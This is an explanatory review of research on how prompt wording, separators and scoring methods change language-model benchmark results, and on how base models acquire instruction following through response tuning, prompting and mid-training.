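Sclar and colleagues measured how much accuracy varied with prompt format on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, keeping the examples and their order fixed. With ten random formats per task, the median spread between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points for the Llama 2 and Falcon models, so the 76-point gap for Llama 2 13B is exceptional. But the spread can only grow as more formats are tried. With 320 formats, the median was 17.1 points for Llama 2 70B, with a maximum of 87.6, and 6.4 points for GPT-3.5, with a maximum of 56.2. The standard deviation is a better guide for someone who picks a format without testing it, and across 500 formats it was about 4 points on a typical task.

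Users can't easily find a good format by reasoning or by gradual adjustment. When one format beat another on Llama 2 7B, it also won on Llama 2 13B only 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Sclar and colleagues also made two small format changes in a row and found that accuracy kept moving in the same direction in about a third of cases, as it would if the three accuracies were in random order.

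Changing the format can also change which model scores higher. When either Llama 2 13B or 70B led the other by at least 2 points under one format, it trailed by at least 2 points under another format 14% of the time.

### One character between examples

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed even less. They varied only the character that separates one worked example from the next, using 30 options such as a comma, a hash sign and a line break. They tested instruction-tuned models on three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and CommonsenseQA. These were the gaps between the best and the worst character, in percentage points:

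| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |

Using a larger model did not reliably help, and the effect varied greatly between benchmarks. GPT-4o, tested only on MMLU, had the widest gap of all, scoring 33.0% with a question mark and 78.6% with an at sign. Most of that gap comes from two of the 30 characters, since the other 28 all gave at least 61%.

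Su and colleagues write that the choice of character can put any model in the lead. Their detailed MMLU scores support this only if the models may use different characters. When the three smaller models all use the same one, Qwen scores highest for 25 characters, Gemma for five and Llama for none. But Llama with a line break (52.0%) beats Qwen with a hash sign (41.5%), so comparing scores from two laboratories that use different characters could easily mislead.

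The most successful remedy was a line at the top of the prompt that names the separator, which raised Qwen's average on MMLU from 49.7% to 63.9%. The line did not always narrow the gap between the best and worst separators, however. On CommonsenseQA, it raised the average of Llama 3.1 8B from 29.9% to 57.8%, but the gap grew from 29 to 46 points. For Llama 3.1 70B, the gap shrank from 40 to 18 points. Su and colleagues also recommend using a line break or an exclamation mark as the separator, because these did well across the models.

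They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on instruction data with randomly varied separators, but this brought no consistent improvement over fine-tuning with the usual line break. There was little to improve, since after the usual fine-tuning the model's MMLU accuracy stayed between 57.0% and 58.1% for all 30 separator characters. The larger Llama 3.1 8B averaged only 39.8%. It is unlikely to know so much less than the 3B model, so its low scores probably have more to do with how it responds to the layout or how its responses are scored.

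### The case against the scoring

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that scoring methods greatly exaggerate prompt sensitivity. Developers train instruction-tuned models on tasks worded in many different ways, so it would be odd if a new wording made them perform much worse.

The two common scoring methods, comparing the probabilities of the answer options and rigidly matching the output to a reference answer, can both penalize a good answer. One of Hua and colleagues' templates asks the model to reply "I have chosen option" followed by its choice. If the scorer compares the probabilities of the options as the next word, it does so too early, because a model following the instruction would write "I have chosen option" first. Rigid matching can penalize a correct answer for its wording. On a benchmark of questions about stories, the usual score counts shared words,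 so "Fifty years" gets half marks when the reference answer is "50 years".

They tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Ministral) and three closed ones (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). The six benchmarks included multiple-choice questions, mathematics, questions about stories and short factual questions. Each had 12 templates, which differed in the wording of the instruction and often in the labels of the options. Besides the usual scoring, they gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the question, the reference answer and the model's response, and had it judge whether the response matched the reference.

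On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's accuracy under the usual scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with 0.5 points with the judge. Average accuracy also rose with the judge, as one would expect if the usual scoring had rejected correct answers. For Llama 2 7B Chat, an older model, the standard deviation fell from 14.1 points to 1.8, so the improvement is not limited to newer models.

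The ranking of the models became more stable too. Hua and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two templates put the models in the same order. These are the averages over all pairs of templates for the four open models:

| Benchmark | Probability scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.15 | 0.50 |

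Scoring without a judge can also work. On the mathematics benchmark, the usual scoring already checks whether two expressions are equivalent, and it produced about as little variation as the judge did.

To check the judge, Hua and colleagues hired three students to mark one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. The students made 10,800 judgements in total. The judge's agreement with the students' majority verdict was 0.92 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was lower for the questions about stories (0.67), where the students also agreed less with one another.

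This criticism applies to the single-character study, which did not use a judge to check answers. For GPT-4o, Su and colleagues searched the output for an answer in an expected form. Their first search pattern extracted answers incorrectly, so they wrote another, but some of the 46-point gap may still come from misread answers. Hua and colleagues did not rerun that experiment or FormatSpread. Their templates changed instructions and option labels, not the separators between examples, so nobody knows how much using a judge would reduce the earlier gaps.

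### What a judge cannot remove

A judge can correct mistakes in marking, but it can't help when the content of the answer changes. If a model answers "Paris" under one template and "Lyon" under another, a good judge will mark one right and one wrong. The students' marks differed across the 12 templates on 27% of the questions. The figure was 14% on ARC-Challenge and 48% on GPQA Diamond.

These percentages overstate the risk of any single rewording, because one deviating template out of 12 is enough to count. On ARC-Challenge, the agreement between templates and Gemma 2's accuracy of about 90% together imply that two randomly chosen templates disagree on roughly 4% of questions. (On the mathematics benchmark, the worked examples also changed from template to template, so wording is not the only cause there.)

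Average accuracy can stay almost constant despite such changes, because a question that goes from right to wrong cancels out one that goes from wrong to right. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis, measures how much the averages hide. For each question, one takes the gap between its best and its worst score across the templates, then averages these gaps to get the local span. The global span is the gap between the average scores of the best and the worst template. The hidden share is

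$$\rho=1-\frac{\text{global span}}{\text{local span}}$$

Suppose that a model answers only the first of two questions correctly with template A and only the second with template B. Both templates average 50%, so the global span is 0. The score on each question changes by 1 between templates, so the local span is 1 and $\rho$ is 100%. Across 11 datasets and four fine-tuned models, $\rho$ averaged 54%, so comparing only the averages of the best and worst templates would miss more than half of the variation on individual questions.

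Sadrieh's main score is based on the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the reference, so some of this variation could come from rigid scoring. But Sadrieh also points out that ranking answers by probability can hide sensitivity. The model is still marked correct if the right option stays even slightly more probable than the rest, although the text it would write may change completely.

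Judges are also sensitive to wording. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested 25 models as judges on 880 items. They gave judges each item with two wordings of the same instruction, asking, for example, whether a statement was "factually correct" or "accurate". Because a model can change its verdict even when the prompt stays the same, they also repeated identical prompts and subtracted the disagreement this produced. Rewording lowered agreement by an average of 18.1 points when judges rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, 5.7 points when they decided whether a statement was true, 4.5 points when they chose the better of two responses, and 3.4 points when they chose the more relevant of two passages. After the researchers allowed for similarities between models from the same company, only the first two effects were clearly above 2 points, the threshold they had set for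 a meaningful effect.

The *JudgeSense* results weaken Hua and colleagues' argument less than they may seem to, because their judge had a reference answer to compare with, while the judges in *JudgeSense* had none. Hua and colleagues also kept their judge's instructions essentially the same within each benchmark. The *JudgeSense* results are a more serious problem for evaluations of essays or summaries, where there is no answer key.

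The argument also leaves out base models, since Hua and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned ones. When Sclar and colleagues scored Falcon 7B, a base model, by matching its generated text, its accuracy correlated at 0.93 with how often it gave any valid answer. Its format sensitivity therefore came largely from whether it answered in an allowed form. A judge might find a correct answer in some of the rejected outputs, but if a program has to read the answer, an unexpected form is a failure even when the content is right.

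### How equivalent prompts diverge inside a model

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, looked for a cause in the hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of a network passes to the next. If two prompts produce hidden states that differ by $\Delta h$, and the difference is small, the change in the log-probability of the next token is approximately limited by

$$|\Delta\log p|\;\lesssim\;\|\nabla_h\log p\|\cdot\|\Delta h\|$$

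The first factor on the right is the gradient, which measures how much a small change in the state changes the output. The second is the distance between the two states. If their product is close to zero, the two prompts must give nearly the same probability.

In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from near 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but the product of the two still rose. Liu and Chu trained an image classifier for comparison, and in it pictures of the same kind of object moved closer together through most of the network. They conclude that language models do not group equivalent prompts this way and so have to learn each wording separately.

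The comparison is not quite fair because they scaled every vector for the image classifier to length one, which limits the distance to 2. A distance of 70 is possible only without this scaling, so some of the growth may come from longer vectors. A high upper limit on the change in output also doesn't mean that the output changes much. They got more direct evidence by forcing the two hidden states to be equal at a chosen layer, which consistently reduced sensitivity. The FormatSpread paper had already found that a simple classifier could tell ten formats apart with at least 98% accuracy from the last hidden state of Llama 2 7B, so that state still contains information about the layout.

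In Qwen1.5 4B, typing errors moved the states the most, followed by stray spaces, capitals and punctuation, and then by synonyms. Liu and Chu's explanation is that a typing error breaks a word into unfamiliar tokens, while a synonym leaves most of the prompt's tokens intact.

They also found that in nine of their 11 models, all with at most 4 billion parameters, the template explained more of the variation in the next token's raw score than the question did. This does not mean the template matters more for the answer, because a template that raises every option's score equally leaves their order unchanged.

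### Training against prompt sensitivity

Sadrieh tried to reduce sensitivity to wording by fine-tuning four base models from the Llama and Qwen families on several wordings of each task. Sadrieh trained them on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with unfamiliar kinds of task. This fine-tuning produced the highest accuracy but did not reliably reduce the variation on individual questions.

One reason may be that different wordings call for conflicting changes to the model. For 57% of the weights in Llama 3.2 1B, at least two wordings called for changes in opposite directions, and averaging the changes shrank them by about a fifth. Sadrieh's method Prompt-TIES first discards the smallest 20% of the changes from each wording. For each weight, it then picks the direction with the larger total and averages only the changes in that direction. If three wordings call for changes of +3, +1 and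 −2, ordinary averaging gives +0.67, while Prompt-TIES gives +2 if it discards none of them. A variant, Prompt-DARE, discards changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate.

In the two small models, with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, these methods nearly halved the variance of a question's scores across templates, with little loss of average accuracy. Much of the sensitivity remains, because halving the variance reduces the standard deviation by only about 29%. Sadrieh does not claim the same benefit for the two 8-billion-parameter models, in which the training changed only a small set of added weights.

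### The size of the effect in current models

On questions with a clear answer, a typical rewording now moves a tuned model's average accuracy by about a point, if the scoring counts correct answers in any form. Hua and colleagues' seven models had standard deviations of 0.5 to 2.0 points on ARC-Challenge with the judge, no larger than the effect of example order that Li and colleagues measured in similar models.

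Their newest model dates from April 2025. For later models, the closest evidence is in *JudgeSense*, which measures changes in individual verdicts rather than in average accuracy. When the models judged whether a statement was true, rewording reduced agreement by 1.6 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash, 3.0 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.4 for Kimi K3. When they rated coherence from 1 to 5, it reduced agreement by 6.2, 18.0 and 7.2 points. Coherence ratings still lost the most agreement when Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the five-point scale to two categories, so the number of available answers does not fully explain why these ratings are less stable.

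## Instruction following without instruction training

Instruction tuning is the usual way to make a base model answer requests. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that base models also answered a wide range of requests after training on responses alone, with no instructions, or on only poems or only school mathematics. One model did so without further training when three hand-written rules adjusted its next-token probabilities. None of these models equalled an instruction-tuned one, but the results suggest that a base model can already match responses to instructions and mostly lacks the tendency to respond at all.

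### A thousand examples

The experiments extend a result by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), who in *LIMA* fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on only 1,000 prompts with carefully chosen responses, about 750,000 tokens in all. They selected 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit and wrote most of the others themselves, in the uniform style of a helpful assistant. They used no preference fine-tuning.

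Crowd workers then compared the responses of this model, LIMA, with those of other models on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's response as good or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model that had gone through RLHF. LIMA could also hold a conversation, although none of its 1,000 training examples contained one.

Zhou and colleagues took this as strong support for their superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns its knowledge and abilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that later training teaches it which format to use with users, out of the many it has seen.

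### Training on responses alone

If later training only selects a format, whether that training includes instructions should matter little. Hewitt and colleagues tested this on two base models, Llama 2 and OLMo, each with 7 billion parameters. They included OLMo because its developers had not deliberately put instruction data into its pre-training text, whereas they could not be sure of this for Llama 2.

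Ordinary instruction tuning minimises the average of

$$-\log p(\text{response}\mid\text{instruction})$$

Response tuning is a variant of instruction tuning that replaces each instruction with an empty string, so the model trains on good responses without seeing which instructions they answer. Both methods used the LIMA examples.

The comparisons used AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 varied requests. A judge model picks the better of two responses to the same request, with a correction that reduces the advantage of longer responses. Each model was compared with the same base model after instruction tuning on LIMA, so a win rate of 50% would mean equal quality. Typical base-model output wins a few per cent of the time, and models that give reasonable responses win more than about 10%.

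Llama 2 7B won 2.4% of comparisons without tuning and 43.3% after response tuning. OLMo's win rate rose from 4.7% to 43.7%. Including the instructions in training therefore helps, but most of the improvement comes without them.

Hewitt and colleagues checked two ways the training might have given the instructions away. Markers in the text named a user and an assistant, which could have been a hint. When they replaced these names with the letters A and B, the response-tuned Llama still had a win rate of 41.8%. Some responses also began by restating the question. GPT-4 found 99 of these among the 1,030 training examples and rewrote them. OLMo's win rate was then 43.3%, almost the same as before.

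The instruction-tuned model in these comparisons was trained on only LIMA's thousand or so examples, so it is not a strong assistant. Response tuning's 43% win rate against it means that response tuning comes close to light instruction tuning, not to the full post-training of a commercial model.

### Why the base model does not answer

A base model might fail to answer because it can't tell which response fits an instruction. It might also be able to tell, but give every response a very low probability. To separate these possibilities, Hewitt and colleagues drew random pairs of instructions from Alpaca, a dataset of 52,000 instructions with responses. For an instruction $i$ with its own response $r$ and another instruction's response $r'$, they checked whether

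$$p(r\mid i)>p(r'\mid i)$$

The Llama 2 base model gave an instruction's own response a higher probability than a response to a different instruction in 80.4% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. The instruction-tuned version did so in 77.4%. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% before tuning and 74.3% after, so tuning did not improve this ability in either model. The test probably understates the ability, because the probability of a whole text falls with its length, so a short response to the wrong instruction can receive a higher probability than a long response to the right one.

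An invented example shows how response tuning can work without any instructions. Someone asks a base model for a tiramisu recipe. Suppose the recipe is 100 times as probable as a biography of Napoleon, but a request for another recipe is 1,000 times as probable as the tiramisu recipe. The model will almost always write another request. Now suppose training makes every text that looks like a helpful response 10,000 times as probable, whatever its subject. The tiramisu recipe is then ten times as probable as another request and still 100 times as probable as the biography. The model gives the right recipe, even though this training included nothing about tiramisu.

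### Poems, mathematics and chess

On this account, response tuning works because it shows the model what helpful responses look like. But training on responses that would be wrong for most requests also worked. Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned the same base models on five narrow datasets, each with between 374 and 1,000 examples. The poetry set, for example, pairs "Write a poem called" and a title with the poem. They then ran the same AlpacaEval comparison against the instruction-tuned models, with these win rates:

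| Training data | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| School mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The models trained on poems, recipes, mathematics or code gave more or less sensible prose answers when asked how the US states got their names. The training left small traces. The mathematics model tended to end its answers on any subject with four hash signs and a whole number, which is how the training solutions mark their final result. It fully followed the format of those solutions only when the request closely resembled a school mathematics problem.

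The models trained on chess were the exception, and responded to almost everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is partly because chess games begin in so few ways. If a model has learned to open with "1. e4" regardless of the prompt, it is already writing a chess game after its first few tokens.

These results are encouraging for anyone who wants a base model to follow instructions, but less so for anyone who wants it to do only one thing. A model trained on poems may start to behave like a general assistant, even if its developer expected it to answer every request with a poem or nonsense and nobody has tested it as an assistant. Hewitt and colleagues advise developers to test such a model as thoroughly as a general chatbot. Some narrow training also has broad effects that are harmful.

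Training on text without instructions can also teach a model to follow them if an assistant wrote the text. Xie, Syu and Lee (2024), in *Non-instructional Fine-tuning*, cut 80,000 web texts in two and had GPT-4 Turbo write a new second half for each. They tested models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations in which GPT-4 marks the model's answers from 1 to 10. Training on the new continuations raised Llama 2 7B from 3.88 to 5.12 and Mistral 7B from 3.73 to 7.29, while training on the original web texts slightly lowered both scores. The improvement therefore came from something in the way GPT-4 writes, even when it is only continuing a web page. As the marker, GPT-4 may favour models trained on its own text, but Mistral also reached 6.87 after training on 10,000 continuations by Claude 3 Haiku, a model from a different company.

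### Three rules in place of training

Since such different kinds of training all produce instruction following, the change they have in common may be simple. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) found earlier evidence for this in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had a tuned model respond to 1,000 requests. At each position in a response, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how it ranked the token the tuned model had chosen. That token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The tokens that shifted most were mostly related to style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot", and the two models differed most near the start of a response.

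At each position, the base model had the tuned model's words to continue from, so we can't conclude from the count that it would have written 78% of the response by itself. In a response of 200 tokens, the two models would still differ about 45 times, and an early difference can change all the text after it. Even a small number of changes can be complicated. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to a weak chess program that agrees with a strong one on 95% of moves. Knowing which moves to change, and how, could still be very complicated.

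They therefore tried to write the change down by hand. They multiplied the base model's probability for each possible next token $w$, given the text so far $x$, by a second probability that comes from fixed rules:

$$p_a(w\mid x)=\frac{p_{\text{base}}(w\mid x)\,p_{\text{rules}}(w\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

As in the formula for preference fine-tuning, $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Each rule gives tokens a score, and $p_{\text{rules}}$ is proportional to $e$ raised to the sum of a token's scores. Before the division by $Z(x)$, a score of +1 multiplies a token's probability by about 2.7, and a score of −5 divides it by about 148.

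| Rule | Scores | Effect before division by $Z(x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Make it steadily easier to stop | The end-of-text token gains 0.06 for each token written | 20 times as likely after 50 tokens, 403 times after 100 |
| Change 15 tokens by fixed amounts | For example, −5 for "I", −6 for "should", +1 for list marks, line breaks and "!" | "I" 148 times less likely, "should" 403 times less likely, list marks 2.7 times as likely |
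| Discourage repetition | −1.5 for any token already used | About 4.5 times less likely |

The penalty on "I" is there because the base model tended to begin with it when it wrongly refused to answer. No rule contains any information about what a given instruction means. (The published code appears to count repetition from the start of the instruction rather than from the start of the response, so the last rule may also stop the model from simply repeating the question.)

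With these rules, Llama 2 7B won 24.4% of comparisons with its instruction-tuned version, about the same as after training on school mathematics. Removing any one of the three rules lowered the win rate, to 16.3% without the fixed changes, 14.3% without the repetition penalty and 10.4% without the rule about stopping.

This is good evidence that a simple change can be enough for basic instruction following, but not that fine-tuning makes the same change. Hewitt and colleagues adjusted the rules by hand, using 56 instructions of their own, so the rules reflect what they had learned about one model's faults. The responses are also often mediocre. Hewitt and colleagues consider only one of the paper's three examples, which they did not select for quality, a really good answer.

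### Prompts that make an assistant

A long prompt can have a similar effect. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wrote 14 conversations between a person and a polite, helpful and accurate assistant, 4,600 words in total. They put these conversations before the user's message and gave the combined text to base models of up to 52 billion parameters, which then replied as the assistant. The models often avoided harmful behaviour too, although the assistant in the sample conversations never refuses a request.

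Askell and colleagues illustrate how prompting a model with a text differs from training on it. Given a prompt of the numbers from 1 to 63, the model predicts 64 next. Fine-tuning on that list makes the model more likely to produce similar lists, but not to begin with 64 in particular. The prompt sets the model's position in a document, while training changes the probabilities it assigns to different documents. The two can be combined by training a model to match, without the prompt, the probabilities that the original model gives with it. People who talked to both versions preferred the one with the prompt about 53% of the time.

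On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the format of the question changed the models' accuracy far more than the prompt did, and adding the prompt did not narrow the gaps between formats. Askell and colleagues also expected prompting to have a limit, because a model that imitates an honest assistant may only sound honest, for example by falsely implying that it can book a flight.

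Lin and colleagues reduced the prompt to about 1,000 tokens. Their method, URIAL, consists of a general description of a helpful and responsible assistant and three sample exchanges. They wrote the sample answers in the style of ChatGPT, usually with a friendly opening, a numbered list and a short summary. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored responses from 1 to 5 for qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety. Llama 2 70B averaged 4.74 with URIAL, compared with 4.67 for Meta's tuned version and 3.33 for the base model with a plain template. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the tuned version scored higher, at 4.47 compared with 4.33 with URIAL.

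### How far prompting falls short of tuning

Later tests were less favourable to prompting. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, ran URIAL on more base models, including the base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI has not released to the public. They used MT-Bench, in which a second request follows up on the first:

| Model | URIAL, first request | URIAL, second request | Tuned, first request | Tuned, second request |
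|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 6.61 | 7.37 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 6.99 | 5.55 | 8.06 | 7.21 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 5.09 | 8.96 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 7.96 | 5.04 | 8.96 | 9.03 |

Llama 2 70B, one of the models in the original URIAL experiments, still scores nearly as well as its tuned version. The gap is much wider for Llama 3 and GPT-4, especially on the second request. URIAL's examples contain only one request each. Examples with two requests raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on the second request from 5.31 to 6.44, but its tuned version scored 7.73. Adding more examples to the prompt stopped helping after 10 to 30.

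Part of URIAL's success also came from how the model picks its tokens. The URIAL experiments always took the most probable next token and penalised repetition. With these settings and no prompt examples, the base version of Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first request, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. A repetition penalty is also one of the three rules that Hewitt and colleagues wrote. Base models also lack consistency across these settings, since the base model's score dropped when its tokens were picked more randomly, while the tuned model did about equally well under all of them.

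Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues then took the URIAL examples apart, much as Min and colleagues had done for classification. These are the scores on the first request:

| Examples in the prompt | Mistral 7B v0.2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions without answers | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Answers without questions | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Each answer moved to another question | 5.04 | 5.69 |
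| Questions with their own answers | 6.99 | 6.95 |

Prompting with answers alone, the counterpart of response tuning, worked nearly as well as prompting with complete examples. Pairing questions with answers to other questions made the models perform worse than giving them no examples. In classification, wrong labels had done little harm, perhaps because even a wrong one-word label shows the model what kind of answer to give. Mismatched answers show it a conversation in which the answers don't fit the questions.

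With the same number of good examples, prompting and fine-tuning performed almost equally well on the first request, but fine-tuning was clearly better on the second. The large gaps to commercial models therefore come at least partly from the amount and kind of post-training, not just from prompting a model rather than changing its weights.

### What further training adds

The evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis came mostly from judges who compared chatbot responses. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used tasks with checkable results, including mathematics, coding and questions that need several steps. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of a task. Performance $P$ grew with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law:

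$$P\propto D^{1/b}$$

The constant $b$ depends on the model and the task. If $b$ were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by $10^{0.2}$, or about 1.6. On such a curve, accuracy keeps rising after the first thousand examples, although it must eventually level off because it cannot exceed 100%.

Raghavendra and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the remaining mistakes. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling with more examples. They conclude that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification.

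They also found that win rates can favour a less accurate model. They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the mathematics copy solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, using the judging instructions from the LIMA paper, preferred the LIMA copy's response in 84.4% of comparisons and the mathematics copy's in 0.24%. On questions that need several steps, the judge did favour the more accurate model. AlpacaEval also relies on a judge model without an answer key, so the win rates of Hewitt and colleagues are evidence that their models respond in an appropriate form, but much weaker evidence that the responses are correct.

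Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of tuning is superficial. They trained a base model to imitate its tuned version by changing only the output layer, which turns the network's final hidden state into a score for each token. For Llama 2, this removed toxic and unsafe responses in their tests as completely as Meta's tuning had. On average, it also produced 78% of the tuned models' gain in truthfulness and 58% of their gain in mathematics. In the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 3.7% to 14.0%, compared with 23.0% for the fully tuned version.

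One of their examples suggests that the new output layer helps the model lay out a solution in order but does not make its addition reliable. The problem asks for the total cost of several kinds of pastry. The base model just adds the prices per dozen. With the new output layer, it correctly works out the cost of each kind, but then adds 204, 160 and 330 and gets 894. The tuned model gets the correct total, 694. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) likewise suggests that reasoning abilities may be less superficial than the earlier findings implied.

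### Task complexity

Part of this dispute is about words, since the original hypothesis never defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "format". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with something one can count. The complexity of a task $T$ at a performance level $\delta$ is the length of the shortest computer program that reaches that level. With access to a model whose weights are $\theta$, it becomes

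$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_{P}\{\text{len}(P):\text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

Here $P_\theta$ is a program $P$ that can use the model, and $\text{len}(P)$ is the program's length in bits, not counting the model or standard software libraries. The hypothesis is that a pre-trained model lets a short program do many tasks that would otherwise need a very long one.

Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program exactly, but any program that works gives an upper limit on it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built programs that contain a prompt, a small set of training examples or a small set of added weights. They used the model to compress the text, so words the model would have predicted anyway add almost nothing to a program's length. Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, training examples among those of middle length, and added weights among the longest.

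The base version of Olmo 3 32B, an open model, reached 72.2% on school mathematics problems with a program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes. None of the three base models in the study exceeded 29.6% with an empty prompt. A program of 151 kilobytes brought Olmo 3 32B to 78.4%. Both sides of the earlier dispute can find support in these results. A few hundred bytes produced most of the improvement, but the last six points required a program about 275 times as long, and much longer programs hardly improved on that.

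The study tested instruction following with IFEval, which adds rules that a computer can check, such as "use only lowercase", to ordinary requests. The score therefore measures whether a response obeys the rules, not its quality. The best score for the pre-trained Olmo 3 7B was 68.5%. A network with random weights reached 26.6%, presumably because meaningless text can still satisfy some rules, such as avoiding commas. To get its best score, the pre-trained model needed a program of about 25 million bits, or 3 megabytes. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits, or just over 1 kilobyte, barely changed the score. For SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, post-training also raised the best score, from 49.6% to 70.5%.

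This helps describe why a base model is hard to steer. A user's prompt is rarely longer than a few kilobytes. If getting a model's best performance takes megabytes of information, no ordinary prompt will supply it, even though the model has the ability. Post-training lets a short request get that performance. However, the measured lengths are only upper limits, so a much shorter, undiscovered prompt may exist.

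The drop after post-training may also be partly specific to these tests. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that the developers of both models included training data for IFEval and for the mathematics problems in post-training, so the models would need little further help with those tests.

They also argue, in reply to critics, that the hypothesis is compatible with the finding that more examples keep improving a model, because better performance may need a longer program. They see no reason to limit "superficial" to what an output layer can learn, and on Olmo 3 7B, training just that layer gave longer programs and lower accuracy than other methods. Their version of the hypothesis is clearer but harder to refute, since they deliberately don't say how short a program must be to count as superficial.

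### Continuations or attempts

All these comparisons score a base model's continuation as if it were an answer. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) object to this practice in *Position*, a paper on how researchers test reasoning, because a likely continuation need not be correct. A good textbook may print a question, then a wrong answer, then an explanation of the mistake. A base model that continues a question with a wrong answer may be writing such a page, but a program that checks only the answer will record a failure of reasoning.

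Chan and colleagues tested 13 base models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on thousands of short arguments. One kind begins "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," and the valid conclusion is that Sam made dinner. The other kind has "Sam made dinner" as the second statement, which does not imply that Ann had lunch. Most of the models usually completed both kinds with the name that had appeared only once, followed by the same words as before. They argue that the valid conclusions are therefore a by-product of a pattern in the text, and that the invalid ones are not really errors, because nothing shows that the model was trying to reason.

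One objection is that pre-training text now often includes instructions with correct answers, which blurs the line between base and tuned models. Chan and colleagues accept this but reply that pre-training text also contains unfiltered faulty reasoning, whereas developers select post-training examples for correctness. They did not test tuned models on the same arguments, so their experiment does not show that tuning removes the pattern.

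The objection applies directly to the low scores of base models. Llama 2 7B's win rate of 2.4% on AlpacaEval shows how rarely it produces a useful response, not how much it knows, and the large gains from three simple rules support that reading. The objection is weaker against the response-ranking result, because that test compares the probabilities of two given texts and does not require the model to write a response. The objection also makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement after tuning comes from better reasoning and how much from a greater tendency to answer the question.

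## What the pre-training data contributes: Qwen2.5, OLMo 3 and a model of pre-1931 text

The OLMo model that Hewitt and colleagues used came with an assurance that nobody had deliberately put instruction data into its pre-training text. Few later models come with that assurance. If a base model was pre-trained on millions of instructions with good responses, its ability to match responses to instructions may come from those examples and not from ordinary text. Comparing models with different training data is one way to find out.

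### Mid-training

Many developers now add a stage called mid-training between pre-training and post-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2026) describes it as typically shorter than pre-training and longer than fine-tuning. The network still learns to predict the next token, but the text is more specialised. It often includes code, mathematics and instructions with responses, mixed with some general pre-training text.

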